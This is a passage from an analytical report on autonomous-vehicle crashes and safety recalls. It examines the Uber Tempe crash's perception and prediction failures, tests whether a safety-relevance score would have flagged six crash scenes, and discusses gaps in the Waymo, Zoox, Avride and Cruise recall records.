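| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The error began in perception: the sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software kept reclassifying her. Prediction made the error worse because the software discarded her earlier positions each time her class changed. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Vehicles and bicycles in a travel lane were assigned the goal of following it. Under these rules, the software could not predict that someone would walk across the road.

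The software recognised the danger only 1.2 s before impact, and then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about braking for false alarms. Even after that second, the software would brake fully only if this could prevent the collision. The operator had been looking down and started steering 0.02 s before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor, so wrong prediction only partly explains the crash.

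A correct prediction 2.5 s before impact would probably have been early enough. By the NTSB's figures, the car was then about 48 m away at 20 m/s. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s³, which gives a stopping distance of about 42 m. By 1.2 s before impact, the car had about 22 m left and needed

$$\frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22.3} \approx 8.4\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

more than the software allowed.

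Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* also describes Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software. This version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 s before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 s before that time. It contained other changes too, so the simulation cannot show how much the better path prediction contributed.

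### Would a safety-relevance score have selected these scenes?

Any score that includes the moment of impact ranks every crash near the top, so a more useful test is whether surrogate safety measures would have marked the scene as risky a few seconds earlier, given accurate tracks of everyone involved. The investigators and companies did not examine this, so the answers below are an analysis of their accounts.

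| Scene | Measured risk a few seconds before | What was unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | High | A speeding driver went straight on from a turn-only lane |
| Cruise, bus | Probably low | The rear section hid the front one |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Probably low for the Waymo car | The pickup faced backwards, at an angle |
| Zoox, driveway | High if the creeping car is assumed to continue | The car stopped |
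| Zoox, motorcycle in San Francisco | Probably high | The motorcycle crossed the lane behind the vehicle |
| Uber, Tempe | High | The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian |

In both the left turn and the Tempe crash, the two road users were about to reach a conflict point at nearly the same time. Exceeding the limit would add to the speeding driver's score. In Tempe, extending the pedestrian's motion at constant velocity would have shown the conflict several seconds ahead, if she walked at a steady pace.

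The score would flag the driveway scene because it is based on the same assumption as the Zoox software, that the other car will keep moving. Suppose the other car is creeping along at 1 m/s, 3 m from the conflict point, and the robotaxi is 54 m away at 18 m/s. If both keep their speed, both arrive in 3 s. If the creeping car stops in a similar recording and the ego vehicle drives past, only counterfactual extrapolation would reveal the conflict.

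The bus crash began as ordinary car-following. Cruise reports only the speed at impact, but suppose the car was travelling at 9 m/s, 18 m behind a bus moving at 7 m/s. The headway would be 2 s, the time to collision 9 s and the required braking 0.1 m/s². With the SafeShift weights, these add up to about 0.7 points, half the 1.4 points for a car closing on another at 5 m/s from 20 m. Extrapolation would raise the score once the bus slowed, but no more than in an ordinary queue. The score does not take into account the joint in the middle of the bus.

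The original SafeShift score, which counts all pairs of road users, might put the scene with the towed pickup in the test set for the wrong reason. The Waymo car approached slowly, so that pair would probably score low. But a pickup pulled at 10 m/s, 1 m behind a tow truck, looks like extreme tailgating, with a headway of 0.1 s, which scores 10 points. A score that counts only pairs with the ego vehicle would avoid this error.

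A score could therefore plausibly find four of the six scenes, but it is a poor way to look for unusual vehicles. Researchers could instead search recordings for articulated vehicles, or for vehicles that point in one direction and move in another for several seconds. Broad classes such as vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist do not distinguish a towed pickup from any other car.

A test may miss the fault even when it includes the right scene. In research recordings, each road user usually has one class and a cleaned-up track. A predictor tested on such a recording of the Tempe crash would have received a steady track labelled "pedestrian", and might have predicted the crossing correctly. The failure depended on changes in the label, which the recording would not have contained. A score calculated from the car's own labels and predicted paths would have reflected those changes, but would have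 shown no conflict until the last two seconds.

### Recalls with other or unclear causes

Several other recalls of driving software since 2025 mainly involve failures of perception or planning, which a better trajectory predictor would not have fixed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that drove into motorway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zones or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns software that might not detect heavy smoke. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns software losing track of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user right next to the vehicle.

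Avride's recall of 223 test vehicles in August 2026 is harder to classify. The vehicles could move into an adjacent lane without yielding to a car already there. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes this to inaccurate lateral manoeuvres "with high confidence", a phrase close to Zoox's, but does not mention prediction. The remedy restricts lane changes when the software identifies a possible conflict, which suggests a change to planning. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May after 16 crashes. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) classifies the crashes by what the vehicles did, such as changing lanes into other cars or failing to slow for them. The same behaviour could come from a missed detection, a wrong forecast or an overconfident planner.

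### What the records leave out

Six scenes are too few to estimate how often predictions cause crashes, and the filings rarely include the amount of driving completed without a crash. Cruise is an exception, having reported one such collision in just over 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. If the turns were independent and equally risky, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about one in 22,000 to one in 4.9 million.

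Companies also describe the causes of their own failures, and they have legal and commercial reasons to present those failures as rare and already fixed. Cruise filed its 2022 report because NHTSA suggested it, and Zoox told the agency that, in its preliminary view, neither braking problem was a defect. Discussions between the company and the regulator can therefore affect whether a failure leads to a recall.

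A filed remedy does not prove that the problem is gone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that started moving again beside stopped school buses, and the company updated its fleet in response. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA later began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo's stated completion date.

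The records also leave out errors that didn't lead to a crash because another driver or a safety operator prevented it, or by luck. Even some collisions fall outside the public reporting rules, including one of the four that NHTSA linked to Zoox's hard braking. For crashes that are in the public record, the type of collision may not show the cause. Uber told the NTSB of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, but the count doesn't show how many of those test cars had braked for a wrongly predicted conflict.

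Companies have some of the missing evidence. Avride reviewed its near-miss records and software disengagements, but its recall report does not include that data.
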